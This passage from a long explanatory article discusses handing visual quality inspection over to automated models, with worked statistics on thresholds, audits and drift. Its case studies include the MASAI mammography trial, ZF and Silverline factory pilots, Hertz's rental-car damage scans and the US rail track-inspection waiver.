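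If the example line sent the most unfamiliar 1 percent of its good parts to a reviewer, it would add at most 99 reviews a day, or about eight minutes of work. The plant can test whether this catches new defects by leaving one known defect type out of training and counting how many parts with that defect reach a reviewer. Parts with a new defect will still get through if they look much like good parts.

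### Reviewers see harder parts

Once the model starts routing parts, reviewers no longer see the obvious defects. With thresholds of 0.0066 and 0.25, the example model rejects 72 of the 100 defective parts, accepts four and leaves 24 for reviewers. The calculation assumed that reviewers miss 10 percent of those 24, but no earlier measurement on ordinary production supports that figure.

The line's unaided inspectors catch 80 of the 100 defective parts. If they catch 92 percent of the 72 that the model now rejects alone, they catch only about half of the other 28. At that rate, reviewers would miss 12 of their 24 defective parts, and the line would have about 16 escapes a day instead of six.

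A miss rate of 50 percent also changes the best thresholds, to about 0.012 and 0.063, which changes the queue again. The plant therefore has to measure reviewers on parts from the queue, recalculate the thresholds and repeat the test until the miss rate and thresholds stop changing. At 24 defective parts a day, collecting 100 defective parts for a test takes at least four days.

Reviewers also see a higher share of defective parts, one in 26 compared with one in 100 before, so they should be more willing to reject, but they may not adjust enough. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), ten people inspected numbers printed on simulated computer chips while the researchers varied the defect rate and the payoffs. The model that best described their choices allowed for "sluggish beta", a tendency to shift their threshold less than the new conditions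 justify.

### Routing by score in breast screening

The best randomised evidence on routing comes from medicine. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the Swedish MASAI trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to that procedure or to one in which Transpara, a commercial model, scored each mammogram and the score determined how many radiologists would read it.

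Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. For the highest-scoring 1 percent, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously false.

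*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed with the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, which are the closest medical equivalent to escapes. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

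| | Routing by score | Two radiologists, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The interval cancer rate with routing was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that routing reduced missed cancers, although the Lund article reports fewer. The result does rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so it is good evidence that 44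 percent fewer readings did not lead to many more missed cancers.

Most of the rise in the share of cancers found comes from the 76 extra cancers at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial's analyses measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also combined routing with visible scores and marks, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

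MASAI's main limitation for factories is that a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting a model accept parts that no inspector has seen. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that also held for the 262 cancers in the trial's standard group, clearing mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 unread would have missed 26 to 34 of those cancers.

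MASAI's approach suits a plant where two people already inspect every part, because most of its saving came from removing a second reading. The example line has one inspector per part, so it would have to add a second inspection for its 1,000 top-scoring parts, which contain about 97 of the 100 defective ones. If the second inspector catches 80 percent of the defective parts the first missed, the line catches about 96 instead of 80, for 10 percent more inspection work. If the second inspector catches only 50 percent because those defects are harder to spot, the line catches about 90.

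The trial also used one make of X-ray machine, one reading centre and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian screening data. With the newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers scoring 10 rose from 87.1 to 93.5 percent, while the share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45 percent. An update can therefore give a score of 10 to more of the defects that inspectors already find without doing the same for the ones they miss. A plant would see only the improvement unless it tracked the defects that got past inspection.

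## Handing over in stages, auditing, and taking work back

A plant that has chosen its thresholds could switch over to them in a day. Going in stages is safer, because each stage yields evidence about the next one while people still catch some of the model's mistakes. The example line, whose model flags 95 of the 100 defective parts and 495 good ones, could use five stages:

| Stage | What people inspect | Parts the model decides alone | Defective parts it accepts alone, per day |
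|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Every part, without seeing the model's findings | 0 | 0 |
| Flags with full inspection | Every part, with the flags in view | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing the lowest scores | The higher-scoring half | 5,000 | about 0.05 |
| Review of flags only | The 590 flagged parts | 9,410 | 5 |
| Model judges all parts | An audit sample | 10,000 | 5 |

When people review only the flagged parts, they still make every rejection, but the model accepts 9,410 parts a day that nobody has looked at. A much smaller first step is to let the model accept only the lowest-scoring half without review. If the scores follow the bell curves used so far, this lets a defective part through about once every 19 days.

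The last stage adds no misses but rejects more good parts, so the decision to take it is mostly about the cost of scrap.

### Conditions for moving on and going back

The plant should write down the conditions for each step before it starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the example line they could be:

| Step | Evidence that permits it | Who signs | What sends the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
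| Show inspectors the flags | Shadow results within the agreed margin for every type of defect | Quality engineer | Inspectors catch fewer known defects with the flags than without them |
| Clear the lowest-scoring half | In 20 days of full inspection, at most one confirmed defect in that half, and no serious one | Quality engineer and plant manager | One confirmed serious defect among the cleared parts |
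| Review flags only | Audits and seeded parts put escapes below the limit for every type | The same two, and the customer if the contract requires it | Escapes above any limit, or a drift alarm that nobody can explain within a shift |
| Let the model reject parts too | Rejecting every flagged part costs less than the reviewers' wages and misses | Quality engineer and production manager | The same alarms, or false rejects above budget |

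As with new versions of the model, the quality engineer signs and the people who built the model only supply figures.

The second row takes 20 days because the lowest-scoring half needs that long to reach 100,000 parts. If inspectors find one defect among them, the plant can be 95 percent confident that this half contains no more than about 0.3 defective parts a day, allowing for the 20 percent of defects that inspectors miss.

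### Shadow running

During shadow running, the model assesses every part, but the plant does not act on its judgements. The plant must hide them from inspectors so that it can still measure how well people inspect unaided.

The useful parts are those on which the model and the inspectors disagree. If their errors are independent, the example line has about 700 of these a day:

| | Defective parts | Good parts |
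|---|---|---|
| Only inspectors reject | 4 | 188 |
| Only the model flags | 19 | 485 |

An expert who doesn't know whether the inspector or the model rejected the part then settles each case. At a minute each, 700 parts take almost 12 hours, so the plant might check a random fifth of them in under two and a half hours.

A defective part that both the inspectors and the model miss adds one miss to each, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The model misses 19 − 4 = 15 fewer defective parts a day than the inspectors, however many they both miss. Shadow running doesn't reveal these shared misses, so it can't establish how many defective parts escape in total.

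*Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection on Surfaces* (Trampert, Masiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a handover of this kind at ZF, a German maker of vehicle parts. The line inspects clutch springs for commercial vehicles. A camera system with conventional image processing used to pass good springs on to assembly and send suspect ones to a person, who looked at them and felt for scratches, but it flagged far too many springs as suspect.

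ZF's quality assurance staff first approved a test set of 386 springs, 88 of them defective. Neither the old system nor the new model passed a defective spring, but the old system was wrong on 27 percent of the set and the model on 3.1 percent. Quality assurance then allowed the model to run beside the old system for some months. The old system was wrong on 16.83 percent of 9,020 springs and the model on 2.80 percent, and ZF shut the old system down.

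The order of events is worth following, but the evidence is mainly about false alarms. Even with all 88 defective springs caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.4 percent. The paper gives no count of defective springs for the longer trial. People re-inspected only the springs that either system had rejected, so a defective spring that both systems passed would have gone to assembly unnoticed.

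### Limits for each type of defect

Suppose 10 of the example line's 100 daily defects are cracks, which can break the part in use, and the other 90 are cosmetic.

| | Cracks missed, of 10 | Cosmetic defects missed, of 90 | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Model | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Handing this line over would cut total misses by three quarters but triple the number of missed cracks. If a missed crack costs 10,000 euros and a missed cosmetic defect costs 50, the daily cost of misses would rise from about 11,000 euros to about 30,000, even though a plant that tracked only total misses would see an improvement.

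Each type of defect therefore needs its own limit, with stricter limits for serious types. The model can take over some types before it meets the limits for the rest. This line could give the model the search for cosmetic defects and have inspectors look only for cracks, which may take them less time than a full inspection.

### Paired comparison and a margin fixed in advance

Before the handover, the plant has to show that the model misses no more cracks than inspectors do, or at least not many more. Because no test can prove that two miss rates are equal, the plant can use a *non-inferiority* test, which checks whether the model could plausibly be worse by more than a set amount, the *margin*. The Swedish breast-screening researchers used such a margin when they ruled out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers.

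The comparison is most efficient when inspectors and the model judge the same parts.

If inspectors alone catch *b* defects and the model alone catches *c*, out of *n* in the test, the difference in miss rates is

*d* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

with a standard error of √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*. Cracks that both catch or both miss drop out of *d*. The model passes if *d* plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin.

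Suppose the plant retrains the model and tests it on 100 cracks. The inspectors and the model both catch 86, the inspectors alone catch four, the model alone catches five, and both miss five. The model's detection rate is one percentage point higher, but the 95 percent interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.9 points worse. If the plant allows the model to be at most two points worse, the model fails because the sample is too small to rule out a larger deficit. About 380 cracks would be enough if the results stayed the same, which is nearly eight weeks of shadow running at ten cracks a day. Testing the inspectors and the model on separate sets would require about 730 cracks for each.

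The plant has to set the margin in writing before the test, because someone who had already seen this result could propose a margin of five points, and the model would pass.

Each updated model should also be compared with the original inspectors rather than with the previous version. If each update is allowed a miss rate two percentage points higher than the last, five updates can raise the miss rate by ten points without failing a test.

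### Why a random audit finds so little

Once people stop looking at unflagged parts, the obvious safeguard is to inspect a random sample of them. On the example line, 5 of the 9,410 unflagged parts are defective. Auditing 300 parts a day takes 25 minutes and finds one defective part about every six days.

On the other days the audit is clean, but by the 3/*n* rule up to 1 percent of the unflagged parts could still be defective, which is about 94 escapes a day. Twenty clean days in a row would lower that bound to about five a day, but a line that really has five escapes a day would have such a run only about one time in 25.

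Random audits are also slow to reveal a rise in escapes. Suppose the plant raises an alarm when audits find seven or more defective parts in 20 days, a threshold that gives a false alarm about 4 percent of the time. If escapes double to ten a day, the alarm still has less than a 50 percent chance of going off in those 20 days.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general reason. The number of random items that someone must check to estimate accuracy *A* with a standard error of *w* is

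*N* = *A*(1 − *A*) / *w*²

For the share *r* of defects caught, it is

*N* = *r*(1 − *r*) / (*w*²*ε*)

where *ε* is the defect rate. The example model happens to score 95 percent on both measures. Estimating its accuracy to within a standard error of one point takes 475 parts, and estimating the share of defects it catches takes 47,500.

### Audits weighted by score

An audit can sample more heavily from the parts most likely to be defective, then correct for this by counting each defective part found as one divided by its chance of selection. On the example line, three of the five unflagged defective parts are among the 578 parts that score just below the threshold, and two are among the other 8,832. If the audit samples 200 of the 578 and 100 of the 8,832, each defective part found counts as about three in the first group and about 88 in the second.

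| Daily audit of 300 parts | Defective parts found in 20 days | Typical error in the estimate of 5 escapes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | ±2.8 |
| 200 near the threshold, 100 elsewhere | 21 | ±3.0 |
| 70 near the threshold, 230 elsewhere | 8 | ±2.2 |

The second audit finds seven times as many defective parts as the random one but gives a slightly worse estimate, because each defective part found among the low scores changes the estimated total by 88. The third audit is better for estimating escapes. Splitting the scores into five bands instead of two would reduce the error to about ±1.7, roughly the same as a random audit of 770 parts a day.

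Marchant and Rubinstein automate this choice. Their method draws a batch, has people label it, uses the labels to update its estimate of where errors are likely, and draws the next batch. It matched or beat the four alternatives they tried on six of the seven test cases. Every part that could be a missed defect must keep some chance of selection, however low its score, or the estimate will leave out the defects that the model is most confidently wrong about.

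### Seeded parts and customer returns

Seeding known defects tests less than a random audit does, but it reveals a decline much faster. Each morning, someone could send 20 known defective parts, drawn at random from a larger collection, past the camera. The model should flag about 19. If the plant raises an alarm at 16 or fewer, it will get a false alarm about once every three months. If the model's detection rate falls to 70 percent, the plant has an 89 percent chance of finding out the same day. A random audit of 300 parts would find no missed defects on more than a third of such days.

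But seeded parts test the model only on defects already in the collection. If a worn tool starts causing a new kind of crack, the model could miss all of these cracks while still flagging every seeded part.

Customer returns can reveal new kinds of defect, but they arrive late. If the number of defective parts that pass inspection doubles from 5 to 10 a day and returns take 60 working days to arrive, the plant will have shipped 300 extra defective parts by then. Customers are also more likely to report a part that breaks than one with a scratch, so returns give a poor estimate of how many defective parts were shipped.

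The three methods cover different gaps, and a plant has time to use all three because twenty seeds and an audit of 300 parts take less than half an hour of inspection a day.

### Drift and its early signs

All these figures describe the line on the day of the test. Drift is a later change in parts, lighting, cameras or defects that makes the model less accurate. In carpet making, for instance, new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns keep changing what normal carpet looks like. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the images of normal product on a schedule and investigating any sudden change in the share of product the model flags.

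The flag rate is a sensitive signal because it can be measured without knowing which parts are defective. The example line has about 590 flags a day, and if only chance is at work, the count should nearly always stay between 517 and 663. If an ageing lamp lowers every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, flags fall to about 415. That drop is obvious on the first day, when misses have risen only from five to about seven.

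It doesn't work for every kind of drift. If the model starts missing ten defective parts a day instead of five and nothing else changes, the daily count falls by five, far too little to notice. A plant therefore needs other signals as well:

| Change | Likely early sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | More or fewer flags on that supplier's parts only | Inspect that supplier's parts in full |
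| New or ageing lamp | Image brightness and scores shift on all parts together | Run the seeded parts, then restore the lighting |
| New or moved camera | An abrupt change in sharpness, position or scores | Return to full inspection and repeat the shadow run |
| New product version | Many parts unlike the training images | Inspect the new version in full until the model passes a test on it |

Changes upstream can also alter the defects that a line produces. Trampert and colleagues mention the example of replacing a conventional oven with an induction oven. The plant's procedure for approving process changes should include the inspection team, because the team needs to know about such changes in advance.

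An inspection system can use one measurement to find defects and a second to detect unfamiliar images. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) proposes this for medical packaging. One mode compares the structure of images to detect defects on the line. The other measures how far an image's features lie from their usual range, and supervisors use it for monitoring.

ZF's spring inspection is an example of drift in a working system. When Trampert and colleagues ran the original model on 16,153 recently made springs, its error rate was 4.42 percent, up from 2.80 percent in the trial. They attributed the increase partly to change over time and partly to kinds of error that the first training data had not covered. A version updated with newer examples had an error rate of 2.58 percent.

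Retraining doesn't always restore accuracy. Szklarzewski and colleagues trained a detector called CFlow separately on good metal parts from two colour groups, and its macro F1 was 0.863 on one group and 0.170 on the other. The low score is based on only ten defective parts, but a plant that changes its camera should still test the retrained model from the beginning.

New reference images can also add pictures of defective parts to the training data. Szklarzewski and colleagues looked for these by running all 19 detectors on the detectors' own training images and listing for expert review any image that six or more flagged.

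### When the model has to be switched off

Taking work back requires the people, space and time that the handover was meant to save. Inspecting 10,000 parts a day at five seconds each takes almost 14 hours. An inspector who looks at parts for six hours of a shift can inspect 4,320, so the line needs three inspectors, plus benches and lighting for them. If the plant has kept only one inspector, 5,680 parts are left over each day, and it has to slow the line, hold those parts, or ship them uninspected.

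Before a plant moves any inspectors to other work, it should decide who will step in if the model is taken out of use and how fast the line will run then. A practice shift every month or two, with the model off and some known defects planted on the line, would show whether the plan works.

The parts made since the last good check are also in doubt. If the plant runs seeded parts past the camera every morning, that is at most one day's output. With a weekly check, it could be 50,000 parts, or about 69 hours of inspection. The plant can find these parts by serial number. It may also be able to run an older version of the model on their stored images, unless the fault was in the camera or the lighting.

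Keeping the model on can be safer than switching it off. Unaided inspectors on the example line miss 20 defective parts a day and the model misses five, so the model would have to get much worse before people alone did better. A plant can usually have inspectors check every part again with the model's flags still visible, or take back inspection of only the affected supplier's parts. It should hide the flags if they have started to mislead inspectors, for example by pointing to the wrong places.

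### The Silverline pilot

Few companies publish the difficulties they had, but *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) reports those from a pilot at Silverline, a maker of kitchen appliances in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal of each cooker hood. A detector marks suspected defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood.

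The factory's overhead lights caused reflections and shadows that made the detector less accurate. The team added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising lens and retrained the detector on new images. The arm couldn't reach some surfaces, so the team moved the camera and replanned the arm's path. The software for two robots used the same message names, and neither robot ran reliably until the team separated the names. Operators at first had to start each program by hand in the right order, which led to mistakes, so the team replaced this with one button.

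After this, the detector was about 85 percent accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit icons on the control panel for defects. The researchers considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every flagged area.

That check catches false alarms but not defects the detector misses, and the paper gives no separate miss rate. The station went from three operators to one, the time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the product 82 percent less often. Operators still formally made the decision, but they were no longer searching as they had before. The pilot thus came close to having operators review only the detector's flags, without published evidence that the detector found the defects they used to find.

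Operators reported significantly less mental demand. Their average technology-readiness score was lower with the new system (2.88 compared with 3.18). In interviews, several said they felt less involved and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the model.

### Damage scans of rental cars

The best-documented dispute over automated inspection concerns the car rental company Hertz. In autumn 2024 it began using UVeye scanners at Atlanta airport. Cameras photograph each car at pickup and return, and software compares the images.

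Hertz's system created and sent damage reports automatically, and an employee reviewed a report only if the customer raised a problem after receiving the bill, according to a company spokesperson in *AI is making sure you pay for that ding on your rental car* (The Star, 2025), republished from the New York Times. A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2025), citing a press report, called Hertz "apparently the only" US rental company that issued damage assessments without human review.

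In one case, neither the renters nor the Hertz employee who inspected the returned car noticed any damage. The scan then led to a $195 bill, with $80 for a dent and $115 for fees. The renters suspected that the scan had mistaken a shadow for a dent. Hertz reviewed the case and confirmed a new dent, so the scan may have correctly flagged damage that people had missed, but there was no independent check.

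Getting a review could be slow. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Hertz that its chatbot could only flag a case for a person to look at later. One customer who emailed instead was told to expect a reply within ten business days, though Hertz's discount for prompt payment ran out after seven. Hertz told The Autopian that customers could also dispute charges by phone or with staff at its locations, but all of these routes begin after the customer has been billed.

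Other companies put human review earlier in the process. Sixt promises in its help centre, quoted in The Drive's *How to Stop Hertz's AI Rental Car Damage Scanners From Screwing You*, that a claim can start only after a staff member has identified the damage as new. However, this written rule does not prove that staff review the damage carefully. The Washington Times (2025) describes a Sixt customer who received a $706 charge with no photographs after a scan, and then calls from a collection agency. Sixt dropped the charge two days after the customer complained to the Better Business Bureau.

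Nobody outside Hertz can tell how often its scans were wrong. By August 2025 the company had scanned over 675,000 rentals at ten airports, and more than 97 percent showed no billable damage, according to CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*. That percentage reflects how often the scans flagged billable damage, not how often they were correct. Complaints don't reveal the error rate either, because customers who pay a wrong bill without arguing leave no record of it, and no customer reports damage that the scanner missed.

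The recorded reversals are of individual bills. Hertz waived one customer's charges of about $350 after his post about them drew press coverage. As of April 2026, a congressional candidate's call for a federal investigation had led to no action, according to Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK's Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission would not say whether it was investigating. The industry held its first open discussion of the scans at a trade show that May. Romjue (2026) stated the lesson in his title, *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*. Two months later, Jalopnik's *Why Taking Pictures Of Your Rental Car Is Still An Important Rule* reported that it was still hard to verify whether anyone checks a scan's conclusion.

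Checking every report before billing would have taken only about one employee working full time for a year. Three percent of 675,000 rentals is about 20,000 reports, which would take some 1,700 hours at five minutes each.

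## What regulators require before human inspection is reduced

US railroads need a regulator's permission to inspect their track less often, whereas Hertz needed none to let a scan trigger a bill. Federal rules fix the number of visual track inspections, usually at two a week on main lines. Inspectors walk the track or drive along it in a truck with rail wheels.

In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which enforces those rules, agreed to halve the required number of visual inspections for railroads that also measure their track by machine. Lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar record the position of the rails under a moving train. This doesn't require machine learning, but a plant handing inspection to a model also has to decide what evidence would let people stop inspecting and what result would make them resume.

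### The railroads' request and the regulator's answer

In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, Gordon (2025) requested a waiver on behalf of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group. FRA (2025) granted part of the request in a letter dated 5 December.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine measurement | Once a month | Once a month |
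| Limit on geometry defects, per 100 miles measured | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects, per 100 miles measured | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to two visual inspections a week | After two months in a row above the limit | From the next inspection week |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |

A geometry defect is a place where the spacing, level or alignment of the rails is outside the limits for the track's speed class. It is severe if trains would have to slow by two or more classes to comply.

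FRA's deadlines are less strict than they look. The railroads' 72 hours would have started when the machine passed over the defect, while FRA's 24 hours start only after a trained person has reviewed the data, which the railroad must do "promptly". Within that time, railroads have to protect the defect, for instance by slowing trains, but they don't have to finish the repair.

The waiver also requires a railroad to give 30 days' notice, train the affected staff and keep the same lines in the scheme for a year. Every defect the machine reports counts towards the limits unless a review of the data shows a measuring error, and someone must check each defect on the ground. Railroads must send FRA monthly figures, which FRA publishes with its own analysis, and report any derailment within 24 hours. They may not lower the defect count by imposing a speed restriction just before an inspection run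 and then lifting it without doing any work. FRA can pause or withdraw the waiver, which expires in December 2030.

A cut from two required inspections a week to one is hardly minor, but *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025) describes "only minor changes" to human inspection.

### What the earlier trials showed

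The railroads' evidence came from trials that began in 2018. According to Gordon, geometry defects on the trial routes fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles measured. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, which supports the waiver, reports that track-caused derailments on those routes' main track fell from 11 to three a year, and attributes none of the three to the kinds of defect the machines check for.

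Frequent measurement probably did improve the track, since it shows maintenance crews where to work. But the defect rate may also have fallen partly because the machines measured more miles. Suppose a machine used to run once a year and found 3.08 defects per 100 miles. If it then runs monthly and the track develops defects as fast as before, the same number of defects is spread over 12 times as many measured miles, and the rate drops to 0.26. Gordon does not report how often the machines ran before the trials, so nobody can tell from his figures how much of the fall came from better track.

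The trials are also weak evidence for the most important part of the request, reducing visual inspections. FRA points out that several railroads never reduced these inspections below the legal minimum during their trials. Their results therefore show the benefit of adding machines but not the effect of removing inspections. FRA concluded only that the trials showed "potential safety benefits". An advisory group of railroads, unions and officials met 11 times to review the results and gave up in March 2024 without a consensus.

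Railroads can use inspection machines as much as they like without a waiver, provided they keep up the visual inspections, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. For this reason the SMART-TD rail union, quoted in Lassen's *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (2025), called the waiver "a business decision". The railroads answer that inspectors freed from routine rounds can spend more time on switches and other equipment that machines measure poorly.

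FRA had refused several such requests in earlier years. In one case, a federal appeals court found the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology. When FRA granted the waiver, it did not endorse the railroads' claims of earlier repairs, fewer injuries and better efficiency. It wrote that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions", but made collecting that data optional.

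### Why both sides' counts mislead

*Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press article published by The Hill, reports results from a two-year test by the freight railroad BNSF. Machines combined with reduced inspections found 4.54 defects per 100 miles on the test section, compared with 0.01 for manual inspections.

BNSF's lower figure, 0.01 defects per 100 miles, can't include everything that inspectors find. In April 2026, inspectors at another railroad, CSX, reported 252 defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection, or 0.44 per 100 miles, which is 44 times BNSF's figure. The BNSF figure probably covers only geometry defects, which are a tiny part of what inspectors report.

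The two figures differ in other ways too. The 4.54 came from a different stretch of track and includes any defects that the remaining visual inspections found there. Inspectors also pass the same mile many times a month, which lowers the number of defects they find per mile inspected. The ratio of 454 to one does not match the railroads' other well-known claim, repeated in Gordon's petition, that BNSF's machines found 200 defects for every one found by eye.

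The track workers' union, BMWED, reports ratios that favour human inspectors just as strongly. It counted 2,560 defects found by people and 157 found by machines in the first month on BNSF's southern lines. But these figures compare every kind of defect that people report with only the geometry defects that machines can measure.

A fairer comparison is possible from records that the railroads filed before they started, as the union summarises them:

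| | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

The machines found about five times as many geometry defects as inspectors did at BNSF and about twice as many at Union Pacific, an advantage far short of 200 to one. At both railroads, about 98 percent of what inspectors found was something other than geometry defects.

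Even on track geometry, BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe defects while its machines found ten. Some of the 42 may have been on crossovers and diverging tracks, which the monthly runs don't have to cover, but the published totals don't separate these from defects on ordinary main track. If the defects were on ordinary main track, they are a reason to doubt that the machines can take over geometry inspection.

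### Faults that leave the rails in place

The main objection is that machines measure the position of the rails but not the condition of what holds them in place. Tony Cardwell, BMWED's president, told the Associated Press that the technology is "a glorified tape measure". He said it can't detect problems such as cracked rails, rotting ties and vegetation growing into the path of trains.

In a letter, twelve senators warned FRA against letting railroads "become overly reliant on technology" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). They wrote that inspectors look for 17 kinds of fault besides track geometry, such as broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions. Representatives Larsen and Titus gave broken rails, drainage problems and washouts as examples.

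BMWED often objects that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from a federation of transport unions, gives the figure as 26 percent of the *types* of defect. FRA's limits cover six geometry measurements, and the senators' 17 other types bring the total to 23. Six out of 23 is 26 percent, so this is probably where the figure comes from. It can't be the share of defects inspectors find, since geometry made up about 2 percent of those at BNSF. The figure doesn't measure how common or dangerous each type is.

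The railroads accept part of the objection. AAR (2025) concedes that people are best at checking vegetation and turnouts, where tracks branch. For other faults, AAR's Mike Rush argued to the Associated Press that if ties rot or the stone under them shifts, the rails move and the machine measures the movement.

Rush's argument is reasonable for slow decay, particularly because the machine measures track under the weight of a train. It is weak for a rail that cracks or a bank that washes out between monthly runs. Norfolk Southern, another freight railroad, answers that special inspections after storms and floods will continue, which would help with washouts but not with rails that break in good weather.

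For faults that only people can see, the cost of fewer inspections is delay. If inspections are *T* days apart and each one finds a given fault with probability *q*, the average time from the fault's appearance to its discovery is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If *q* is 80 percent, a fault goes undetected for an average of about 2.6 days with two inspections a week, 5.3 days with one a week, and 11.4 days with the two a month that the railroads wanted. Halving the number of inspections doubles the delay. If inspectors with more time per mile found more faults on each pass, that would offset only part of the increase, because *q* would have to exceed 100 percent to restore the old average.

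A 2021 derailment that killed three people at Joplin, Montana, provides evidence for both sides. The senators quoted the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusion that automated inspections "do not capture the diverse array of unique track hazards detectable to human inspectors". But the same investigation found that the railroad's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Requiring human inspections therefore has limited value if inspectors have too much track to cover.

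### The first months under the waiver

Union Pacific began using the automated track inspection (ATI) waiver in March 2026, and BNSF in April. CSX followed on 1 July with 4,516 miles of track, including most of its lines along the Interstate 95 corridor, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). CSX declined to collect the optional data on the claimed benefits.

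In April, CSX's machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 measured miles, or 0.22 per 100 miles. That rate could rise almost ninefold before FRA's limit brought back the old inspection schedule. If all those miles were on the lines in the scheme, the machines passed over each mile about six times that month. A single monthly run that found the same 60 defects would give a rate of 1.3 per 100 miles, much closer to the limit. Measuring more often improves safety by finding defects sooner, but it also makes the limit easier to meet.

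CSX also calculated the rate for all 40 of its subdivisions as one group. One subdivision of average size could have 50 more defects, about 7.5 per 100 miles, and the group's rate would rise only to 0.41. If the group exceeded the limit, though, all 40 would go back to two inspections a week.

A more basic weakness is that the limits count only defects the machine finds, so a machine that misses more of them appears to be running over better track. The limits also don't cover rotten ties or cracked rails, no matter how many inspectors report. FRA can check the machines by running its own measuring cars over the same lines, and it can pause a railroad's waiver if FRA inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's. These checks are better evidence than the limits, but the letter only permits them and doesn't set a schedule.

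False alarms are harder to judge. When inspectors went to verify defects CSX's machines had flagged, they could not find 33 percent of them. Some were presumably measurement errors, but others may have been real faults that appear only under a train's weight, so a person with hand tools on empty track would not see them.

BMWED (2026) reports that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles of track untested in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100. Under FRA's conditions, railroads are not supposed to reduce visual inspections on any mile that a machine has not measured that month.

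Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August. Two trains have since derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on a line the waiver covers, but the company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections there. The derailments are therefore not evidence against the waiver. In its letter, FRA applies the same reasoning to good results, since data from a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't show that fewer are safe.

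FRA plans to decide after the first year whether to allow further cuts. One year of derailment counts alone will be a poor guide. If the lines in the scheme averaged ten track-caused derailments a year, they would still have 15 or more about one year in 12 by chance. BMWED is asking Congress to pass the Secure Tracks Act, which would require two visual inspections a week.

### Injectable drugs

Drug regulators ask for the direct comparison that the railway waiver lacks. Chapter 790 of the US Pharmacopeia requires makers to inspect every filled container of an injectable drug for visible particles. The accompanying guidance, chapter 1790, allows a machine to replace people if it detects defects at least as well as they do. Makers usually show this with the Knapp test. Annex 1 of the EU's manufacturing rules for sterile drugs sets the same standard. It also requires makers to run containers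 with representative defects through the machine before start-up and at intervals during each batch.

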